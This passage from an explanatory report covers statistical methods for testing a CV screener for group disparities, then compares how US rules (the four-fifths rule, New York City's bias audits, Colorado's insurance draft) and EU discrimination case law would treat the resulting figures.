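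One method for certifying violations uses empirical likelihood. It finds the smallest reweighting of the people in the data that would bring the disparity within the tolerance. The more uneven the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence of a violation. For COMPAS, whose positive predictive values are higher for black defendants than for white ones, the method gives a gap of at least 2.5 points with 90% confidence. That certifies a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3.

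The 2.5-point limit is too high because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as known exactly. ProPublica's counts include only about 850 white defendants with higher-risk ratings, and allowing for the uncertainty in their rate lowers the limit to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. Tang and colleagues certify a violation of the 1-point tolerance at both levels, but with this correction it could be certified only at 90%.

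They also propose two methods for screening, where missing a problem is worse than a false alarm. In a simulation with 26 small groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance, the more sensitive screening method found 58% of the violations and the certification method found 19%. On average, 16% of the groups the screening method flagged were false alarms, compared with 4% for certification.

Screening for possible problems before investigating them is sensible, but part of the calculation in these methods compares two random halves of the same group, which reveals nothing about how that group differs from others. With enough data, that comparison raises an alarm about 5% of the time, even for a group with no disparity. Flagging every group whose measured gap exceeds the tolerance would be simpler and easier to explain.

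### Shuffling and resampling

Some metrics have no convenient formula for the standard error. For these, the simplest way to estimate the effect of chance is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time.

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that shuffling the group labels works for selection rates but can mislead for error rates and the AUC. Shuffling treats men and women as alike in every respect, whereas the tester only wants to know whether one metric is equal. For the true positive rate, the data include 320 qualified women, but after shuffling, the "women" include about 368 qualified people, because a larger share of the men are qualified. The shuffled rates therefore vary less than the real ones. The standard error is only 3% too small in this example, but the mistake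 grows with the difference between the groups.

DiCiccio and colleagues, most of whom worked at LinkedIn, fix this by dividing the gap by its standard error in every shuffle and comparing those ratios instead of the raw gaps. For the true positive rate, the tester can also shuffle the labels among qualified applicants only. DiCiccio and colleagues warn that some open-source fairness packages use permutation tests that are not valid for their stated purpose.

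A tester can use the bootstrap to check whether a system is within a tolerance. An ordinary permutation test cannot show this because it only tests whether the gap is zero. For the bootstrap, the tester draws 2,000 applicants at random from the original 2,000, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and calculates the gap. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 90% of the results as an approximate confidence interval and compares it with the tolerance as before.

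### Testing many groups

Checking many groups raises the risk of false alarms, as does checking many score bands. When 20 subgroups are each tested at the 5% level, Chhun and colleagues put the chance of at least one false alarm at 64%, even if the model is perfectly fair.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups is tested at the 0.25% level. This makes real gaps harder to find. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It is better suited to finding possible problems for someone to investigate.

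Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for all groups at once:

1. Measure the disparity for every group.
2. Resample the data and measure every disparity again.
3. Record the largest change in any group, after scaling the changes so that tiny groups don't dominate.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the value that the largest change stays below 95% of the time to set the limit for every group.

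This accounts for overlap between groups such as "women" and "women over 50", which Bonferroni's correction ignores. Cherian and Candès also have a less strict method for flagging groups, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. They set that limit at 10% and used the method on 58 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data, looking for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average.

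If a system must pass an equivalence test for every group, checking more groups makes a fair system less likely to pass. With ten independent comparisons, each with 80% power, its chance of passing is only 11%. Checking more groups doesn't increase the risk of wrongly passing an unfair system, so no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary.

Subgroups are still worth testing because a subgroup's result can differ from the whole group's. The selection rate for women over 50 is 14 points below the men's, with a 90% interval from 8.4 to 19.6 points. At a tolerance of 10 points, the classifier passes for women as a whole, but the result for women over 50 is undecided. At 5 points, the result for women as a whole is undecided, and the classifier fails for women over 50, even after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons.

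When a group is very small, even rejecting every member may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to reach significance in a group of a given size. The screener rejects 62.4% of all applicants, so it would reject everyone in a six-person group about 6% of the time by chance alone, which is above the 5% significance threshold. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120.

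That paper recommends treating the results for such groups as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how they relate to the protected attribute. For example, someone could check how the screener scores career breaks without waiting for enough applicants from every small group.

### Choosing the tolerance

No statistical method can determine the tolerance. Chhun and colleagues conclude that no universal, scientifically grounded threshold exists, and advise companies to consider how large the gap is, how certain it is, and what it means in practice. They also suggest checking whether the conclusion changes under slightly different thresholds or groupings.

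Many testers borrow a tolerance, usually from the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates using a ratio of 0.80. *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) turned this ratio into a limit of 1.25 on how much a model's error may grow when it judges a similar person. Growth in error is a different quantity from a selection rate, so a hiring benchmark is a weak reason for choosing that limit. Chhun and colleagues point out that the ratio can be useless even for selection rates. If a bank approves about 95% of applicants for consumer credit, the approval rates of two groups will hardly ever differ by 20%.

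It is better to start with the harm that the tolerance would permit. At the men's rate, the screener would shortlist 320 of the 800 women. A tolerance of 5 points allows it to shortlist 40 fewer. A tolerance of 10 points allows 80 fewer, or a quarter of the 320, which seems hard to defend for access to jobs. If the employer raised the cut-off until only 10% of the men passed, even a 5-point tolerance would allow women half the men's chance. It therefore makes sense to limit the ratio of the two rates as well when decisions are selective.

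The employer could also base the tolerance on what is achievable. If another screener finds qualified people equally well with a gap of 2 points, a tolerance of 10 points is hard to justify. The amount of data is a bad basis for the tolerance, because companies with few applicants would then get the most lenient limit.

The tolerance can be stricter for gaps that disadvantage one group than for gaps that disadvantage the other. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a test for this, which would suit a tester who worries more about one group falling behind. But EU law protects men as well as women, so the looser tolerance needs a justification too.

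### Fixing the plan in advance

A tester who sets the tolerance after seeing the interval of 2.4 to 9.6 points is choosing whether the classifier passes, so the stated 5% risk of a wrong pass no longer holds.

Choosing the metric or the groups afterwards has a similar effect, even if the tolerance stays fixed. Suppose a system's true gap is exactly at the tolerance on each of five independent measures. It has a 5% chance of passing any one of them but a 23% chance of passing at least one, so a company that reports only the best result more than quadruples its risk of a wrong pass.

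The written plan should therefore name the metric, the groups, any factors to hold constant, the tolerance, the confidence level, the method for calculating the interval and the number of people to test. Huang and Hooker also recommend recording the model version and storing the complete data with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. If the company deposits the plan with someone else before the test, outsiders don't have to rely on the company for the plan's date.

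The plan also has to specify what happens after an undecided result. Testing again with more applicants is reasonable, but repeated tests increase the risk of a wrong pass unless the method accounts for them, as the sequential test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) does. More data may not help much, though. If the screener's true gap is 6 points and the tolerance is 5, the employer would need about 29,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a clear fail, so it would do better to find out why the screener rejects so many women over 50.

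## Tests that United States rules prescribe

EU law leaves testers to decide what to compare between groups and how large a difference to tolerate. US regulators have sometimes prescribed one or both, most famously in 1978, long before employers used classifiers to read CVs.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group.

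The CV screener passes because its impact ratio for women is 0.85, above the minimum of 0.80. It could have shortlisted 16 fewer women and still passed. A perfectly accurate screener would have a ratio of exactly 0.80 and only just pass.

However, the screener's 6-point gap is statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee safety. The text published by the EEOC (2024) contains several qualifications:

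- A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group disproportionately from applying.
- A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual.
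- If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider a longer period, or results from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.
- If an employer has kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when a group is underrepresented in the job.

The CV screener therefore passes the rule of thumb, but the employer could still have to argue about whether a shortfall of 48 places for women is practically significant.

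These qualifications are necessary because the ratio does not account for sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed in 1979 that the rule could produce large errors in both directions. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and a screener gives everyone a 40% chance of selection. One sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 35% of the time. If the women's chance is instead 30%, the screener will still satisfy the rule nearly 40% of the time.

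American courts have not settled on one test. Some rely on the four-fifths rule and others on statistical significance, and the two often give different results. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), almost all black and white police officers passed a drug test, so the ratio of their pass rates was close to 1. But the difference was statistically significant, and the appeals court accepted it as evidence of disparate impact. By that standard, the CV screener's gap would also be evidence of disparate impact.

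The Guidelines also don't cover age or disability, and they require records by sex and by race but not by combinations of the two. The impact ratio of 0.65 for women over 50 is well below the threshold, but the rule doesn't apply to it.

Finally, under the Guidelines, the agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If the employer eventually hires 60 of the 1,200 men and 40 of the 800 women, or 5% of each, the agencies would not usually examine the screener, although it removed women at a higher rate. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates had passed a promotion exam at only 68% of the white rate, but the employer then promoted a larger share of black candidates than of white ones. The Court held that these promotions did not help the people who had failed the exam.

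### What a failed test means in disparate impact law

The four-fifths rule provides evidence for a claim of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs*, the Duke Power case, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, sets out the three steps of a claim:

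1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The ratio is used only in the first step, to assess whether a procedure has an adverse impact. If it does, the Guidelines require the employer to validate the procedure, for example with data showing that its scores predict job performance. The CV screener shortlists 70% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, which would be good evidence if "qualified" measured how well people do the job. The employer would also have to look for alternatives that work about as well with less adverse impact.

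The first step could be difficult for a worker challenging a classifier, because a model may combine hundreds of features and the worker can't see which of them caused the gap. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and this exception may be important for machine learning.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation but sets no threshold. Since July 2023, the city has prohibited employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

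The city's rules fix almost every choice that a tester would otherwise make:

1. The auditor compares two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC.
2. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate.
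3. If the tool gives people scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it.
4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest rate in the same comparison to get the impact ratio.
5. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and report the number of people in the category and their rate.

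For the CV example, the second step gives the earlier ratio of 0.85. But if the auditor treats the screener as a scoring tool, the third step applies. Assuming again that scores are evenly spread within each band, the median is about 42, and 51.6% of the men and 47.6% of the women score above it. The ratio rises to 0.92, although the employer's shortlist has not changed. The median is a convenient cut-off because an auditor can calculate it for any scoring tool. But the ratio in the band above 75 was 0.40, so the median is of little use for judging an employer that interviews only the top scorers.

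Testing the 14 combinations is useful, but with so many groups, some low ratios are likely to occur by chance. If 2,000 applicants were split equally among the groups and a screener gave everyone the same 37.6% chance of selection, the lowest impact ratio would typically be about 0.7. The rules don't require confidence intervals, so a reader of the published table cannot tell such a result from a real disparity.

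The 2% exclusion prevents some of the most erratic ratios. But if the screener rejected all 20 applicants from a small minority, the exclusion would also let the auditor omit that group's ratio. The summary would still have to show the group's 20 applicants and their selection rate of zero.

No result makes a tool illegal under Local Law 144. An employer with a ratio of 0.30 may keep using its screener, as long as it publishes the figure. Rejected applicants could then cite the figure in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing anything.

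### How many employers complied

Few employers appear to have published audits. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough influence to put its tool outside the law, and outsiders have little chance of checking that decision. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that the law did not apply or that the employer had ignored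 it.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, also found fault with the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one.

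The agency had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which explains part of the difference, according to a statement from the Comptroller's office reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Relying on complaints can't solve this, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

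This record is weak evidence against prescribed calculations themselves, because the arithmetic is easy and the problems mostly concern who has to do it and who checks it. It does show that a standard table gives the public little to compare when only a few employers publish one.

### Colorado's tests for insurers

Colorado went further for insurance and proposed a test with both a fixed calculation and a threshold. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers, which worked roughly as follows:

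1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address.
2. It uses a regression to compare the approval rates of Hispanic, black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. The draft allows adjustments for only a few factors: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least 5 percentage points, the insurer has to investigate which of its outside data contribute to it.
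4. The insurer makes a similar comparison of premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5%.

If Colorado's thresholds applied to the CV screener, its 6-point gap would lead to further investigation, even though the screener passes the four-fifths rule. Both results are correct, because the two rules measure the gap differently and have different consequences. Exceeding the Colorado threshold starts an inquiry into causes.

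The two-stage design seems sensible, because the first comparison cannot show why approval rates differ. An insurer may legitimately consider serious illness, but the draft does not adjust for it. A difference in illness rates between groups could trigger the second stage even if the outside data had no effect. Not adjusting for illness creates some work for the insurer, but it prevents the insurer from choosing its own factors to explain away the gap.

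Requiring statistical significance is less satisfactory, because an insurer with few minority applicants could avoid the second stage despite a large gap. Errors in estimating ethnicity could have the same effect.

Huang and Hooker observe that neither Colorado's test nor the one New York State set out for insurers in 2024 specifies the fairness criterion it is based on. They identify two such criteria, conditional parity and the absence of proxy discrimination. Naming the criterion would help insurers understand what their regressions are supposed to test.

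However, Colorado repealed its general AI law, the 2024 Colorado AI Act, before it took effect. The act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions.

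According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date.

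In an executive order of December 2025, the federal government criticised the "patchwork" of state AI laws and gave Colorado's original rules on algorithmic discrimination as an example (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In May 2023, the EEOC was still applying the four-fifths rule, now to AI selection tools. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to assess these tools for adverse impact, called the ratio a rule of thumb, and warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool someone else built. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

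In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its offices to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal funds.

The Office of Legal Counsel went furthest, declaring the EEOC's Guidelines unconstitutional in an opinion dated 9 June 2026. Its reasoning also applies to fairness testing more generally. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so liability for such effects pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court found that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results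 of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

The opinion therefore reads Title VII narrowly:

- An employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
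- The worker must also prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking its costs into account.

On this view, disparate impact is only a way to uncover practices that probably reflect *intentional* discrimination. This reading would exclude most of the cases in which a group fairness test is useful, such as a screener that penalises career breaks because of a pattern in its training data. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which the Court decided accepting that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The opinion's answer is that the trial court's finding about intent was controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

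The opinion's criticism of validation is partly fair. By its count, studies that compare scores with job performance have 34 "essential" documentation requirements, which is a lot for a small employer. But its examples include averages and standard deviations, which any company selling a CV screener should be able to produce.

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) takes the opposite view. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that disparate impact law rightly tests whether such tools measure what the job requires. This is a good answer to the charge that the law demands quotas, since an employer can keep a practice with unequal results if it can justify it. But it does less to address the worry that some employers will adjust their results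 to avoid having to justify their practices.

Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026 and called the Guidelines "unlawful and unconstitutional" in its announcement. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding its parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The available reports do not show that the EEOC has issued the final rule.

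The data needed for testing may also become scarcer. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 and the other reports on the make-up of employers' workforces. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the commissioners' 2–1 vote only opened the proposal for comment, so employers must still file for now. If the EEO-1 is abolished, New York City may have to write its own list of categories, because its audit rules refer to the federal list.

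None of this repeals Title VII. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability will survive even if the Guidelines do not. Workers can still sue, courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading, and state laws remain in force. An American employer therefore still has good reason to test its screener, but it has to be careful how it uses the result. For example, Title VII prohibits using different cut-offs for men and women on employment tests.

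Removing an unjustified penalty for career breaks for *all* applicants should be safer. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even neutral changes are discriminatory if an employer makes them to alter the racial balance, and it cites a decision extending the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact claim, where an employer can lose because it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

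### What a fixed test gains and loses

Here is how the same screener fares under the different rules, treating the Colorado draft as if it applied to hiring and to sex:

| Test | Result for women | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of 0.85 | Usually no finding of adverse impact |
| Local Law 144, selection | Ratio of 0.85 | Publish |
| Local Law 144, scores | Ratio of 0.92 | Publish |
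| Colorado draft | Significant gap of 6 points | Investigate the causes |

When a rule fixes the calculation, anyone who knows the rule can compare different employers' figures. Two providers' figures are not comparable in this way if each provider chooses its own metric, as the draft European standard allows. A fixed calculation also makes it harder to search for a flattering metric after seeing the results, and it spares small employers some difficult statistical decisions. The banks and insurers that Chhun and colleagues consulted had high expectations that supervisors would clarify how to apply the fairness rules.

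But Chhun and colleagues conclude that choices of groups, metrics and thresholds "cannot be entirely standardised", because they depend on the use, the available data and the purpose of the test. The median cut-off and the omission of age from the New York audits illustrate the problem. A fixed threshold also gives a provider that has reached 0.80 little reason to keep looking for the cause of the remaining gap, even if removing it would be easy.

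Fixed requirements may also reduce investment in accuracy. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms invest less in it when they expect to have to equalise outcomes, especially where better models would matter most. This is an objection more to requiring equal outcomes than to requiring measurement, and Local Law 144 requires only measurement.

Prescribing a minimum calculation therefore seems easier to defend than prescribing a verdict. Every provider of a CV screener could report selection rates by sex, age and ethnic origin at the cut-offs its customers use, with the number of people and a confidence interval for each rate. It could then add the comparison it considers most appropriate and explain why. Readers could compare the same figures across products, and a provider with an unusual use could still show why those figures were misleading.

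## When a measured disparity is discrimination under EU law

If one of the women over 50 whom the CV screener rejected sues the employer, the court must decide whether the screener puts women at a particular disadvantage and, if it does, whether the employer can justify using it. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so the impact ratio of 0.85 for women does not decide her case.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

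Directive 2006/54 contains the main rules on sex discrimination at work. In training slides on AI and equality law, Luetz (2026) picks out three of its articles: Article 2 (definitions), Article 14 (the prohibition of discrimination) and Article 19 (the burden of proof).

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of her sex than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. A screener that deducted points from applicants for being women would discriminate directly, whether or not anyone intended it. Employers can defend this only in narrow cases, such as an acting role that requires a man. Age is an exception, because Directive 2000/78 lets employers justify even direct differences in treatment based on age if the treatment pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

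Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. A penalty for career breaks is a typical example. Such a practice is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Some neutral-looking features are so closely tied to sex that using them is direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A screener that penalised maternity leave would therefore probably discriminate directly, while one that penalised every gap in employment would at most discriminate indirectly. It is less clear whether a model that infers sex from hundreds of weak clues discriminates directly or indirectly. The answer could decide a case, because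 an employer can hardly ever justify direct discrimination.

A claim of indirect discrimination goes through these steps:

1. The claimant identifies the practice, here the use of the screener or one of its criteria.
2. She identifies the protected group it disadvantages and the people in a comparable situation with whom the court should compare that group.
3. She presents facts from which the court can presume a particular disadvantage.
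4. The burden of proof shifts to the employer, who can try to show that those facts are wrong or misleading.
5. If that fails, the employer has to justify the practice.

### Who is comparable with whom

In *Allonby* (2004), the Court of Justice held that the contested rule determines who belongs in the comparison. The inequality must also come from a single source that could correct it. In the CV example, that source is the employer, so the comparison should cover its applicants.

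Whom to compare is open to argument. Wachter and colleagues discuss a job that Amazon advertises online. The comparison could cover everyone in the world who might have seen the advert, everyone who applied, or only the applicants who meet the job's minimum requirements.

For the CV screener, this choice could decide the case. The screener selects 40% of all male applicants and 34% of all female applicants, but 70% of qualified applicants of each sex. If the court accepts that only qualified people are comparable, the claimant cannot show a particular disadvantage. Her claim then fails at the third step, and the employer does not have to justify using the screener.

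The claimant could reply that "qualified" is the managers' opinion, and that the employer must prove the screener's accuracy later, as part of its justification. That reply seems right when the label is a judgement about people. But if the job requires a medical licence, it makes sense to leave applicants without one out of the comparison from the start.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and EFTA countries. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself show ethnic origin. It required a specific comparison between ethnic groups. It took the same approach in *Maniero* (2018), which concerned a scholarship open only to people who had passed a German law examination.

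Wachter and colleagues contrast these rulings with a Swedish case about a job that required good Swedish. The Swedish Labour Court accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found the requirement justified. A tester who recorded only whether applicants were born abroad may therefore have good evidence in one court and almost none in another.

### How large a gap has been enough

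The Court's main guidance on statistics comes from *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, and in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women able to meet the requirement. It found that these figures did not, on their face, show that a *considerably* smaller percentage of women could meet it.

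However, the court added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the government won because it could justify the rule.

The screener's gap is smaller than the one in *Seymour-Smith* in percentage points (6 against 8.5), but larger in relative terms (an impact ratio of 0.85 against 0.89). The defendant could cite the first comparison and the claimant the second. The claimant's case would be stronger if the gap recurred in several years' applications.

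Many of the other cases concern rules that disadvantage part-time workers, and there the Court has often looked at how many of those workers are women:

| Case | Figures | What the Court concluded |
|---|---|---|
| *Rinner-Kühn* (1989) | 89% of part-time workers were women | Enough to presume discrimination |
| *Schönheit* (2003) | 87.9% of part-time workers were women | Enough |
| *Elbal Moreno* (2012) | At least 80% of part-time workers were women | Enough |
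| *KfH* (2024) | 85% of part-time and 68% of full-time workers were women | Men need not be the majority of full-time workers |

In *Nolte*, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that a 60% share of women among the people affected would probably be far too low to indicate discrimination. That share is a poor guide for the CV screener. Women are only 42% of the people it rejects, mainly because they are only 40% of the applicants, so a court that expected most of the rejected applicants to be women would miss the disadvantage.

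In *KfH*, a German dialysis provider paid extra for overtime only after an employee had worked more than full-time hours, so part-time staff rarely qualified. Women made up most of both the part-time and the full-time staff. But the published percentages imply that about 58% of the women worked part-time, compared with 35% of the men, so the rule affected a larger share of women. Similarly, a screener could disadvantage women even if most of the people on its shortlist were women.

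The Court set a lower threshold in *CHEZ* (2015), holding that a particular disadvantage does not have to be serious, obvious or especially significant. In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, while its customers elsewhere had meters they could read. Yet in *Villar Láiz* (2019), about the pensions of part-time workers, the Court again asked whether a rule affected a "significantly greater proportion" of one sex. It is unclear how much the two formulas differ in practice.

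Wachter and colleagues explain that no fixed threshold has emerged because the acceptable size of a gap depends on the kind of harm, how many people suffer it and whether they belong to a vulnerable minority. In a case about Czech special schools, for example, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, took into account that Roma children made up 50–90% of some classes while Roma were about 2% of the population. It also matters when the gap is measured, because a rule that harmed mostly women when a government introduced it may affect both sexes equally twenty years later.

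National courts have to decide whether the statistics are valid, representative and significant, and a confidence interval helps them do so. In the CV example, the interval of 2.4 to 9.6 points makes it hard for the employer to blame the whole gap on chance, but it also means the true gap could be fairly small.

### What a claimant can prove without the data

A rejected applicant usually doesn't know any group's selection rate, but she can rely on other evidence. Wachter and colleagues list three kinds besides statistics: common sense, inferences from the circumstances, and situation testing, which some courts are reluctant to admit. They find that claimants outside the United Kingdom have seldom used statistics.

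The Court of Justice has also made it easier to reach the point where the burden shifts:

- In *Danfoss* (1989), women's average pay was about 7% lower than men's, under a pay system that employees could not understand. The employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.
- In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer.
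- In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), it allowed a claimant to rely on general labour market statistics if she could not easily get figures for the workers concerned.

*Danfoss* fits classifiers well because few employees could understand how a machine-learning model scores them. The women in *Danfoss* still had to show a difference in average pay, so a model isn't presumed unlawful just because it is opaque. But an employer that has never tested its screening model will find it difficult to rebut even rough figures.

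### What the employer has to justify

Finding qualified people quickly is a legitimate aim. To show that the screener is appropriate, the employer could present evidence that it shortlists qualified applicants far more often than unqualified ones. The same evidence would help to validate the screener in the United States.

Necessity is harder to prove. Suppose the screener deducts points for career breaks, and the provider can produce a version without this penalty that finds qualified people equally well and shortlists more women. The penalty is then unnecessary, however accurate the original screener was. An employer should therefore keep the results for the alternatives it rejected as well as for the screener it chose. General claims that a feature predicts performance are not enough. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court held that mere generalisations could not show that the British government's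 rule encouraged recruitment.

The employer must justify the disadvantage, even if it bought the software from a provider. Guidance from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) stresses that employers are responsible if an algorithm discriminates, even by accident. The provider's compliance with the AI Act is not a defence. The provider's test reports can be useful evidence, but they may support the claimant's case as easily as the employer's.

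### Why fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to automate fairness under EU law. They argue that a program that tests for discrimination needs to know in advance which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large, and which aims can justify it, but that EU law deliberately leaves these questions to judges, who can consider the circumstances of each case. In their view, developers who fix the answers in code take over decisions that belong to the courts.

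Wachter and colleagues think the present situation is unsatisfactory because flexible rules let companies choose whichever fairness metric suits them. Older cases also often began when someone felt unfairly treated, for example because of a rude remark or a colleague's higher pay. When an algorithm never shows someone a job advert, that person has no such clue. They therefore want courts and companies to use the same basic statistics, such as conditional demographic disparity, while judges continue to interpret them.

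The argument is convincing about whether a disparity is discrimination, but much less so about measuring the disparity. Counting how many women a screener shortlists doesn't require a judge. Setting a threshold is the difficult case between the two, because the AI Act makes providers do it before any court has looked at their system. They have to make a choice that a judge might reject. But they can report the counts for each group and cut-off, so that a court can repeat the comparison with different groups or a different tolerance.

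### Facebook's job adverts

The campaign organisation Global Witness tested how Facebook distributes job adverts. It placed adverts for real vacancies in several countries without targeting them by gender, and let Facebook's delivery system choose who saw them. In the United Kingdom, it found that men were 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women were 95% of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses.

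Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, joined Global Witness in a complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men saw 90.9% of the adverts for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher. The figures are for several countries combined, not the Netherlands alone.

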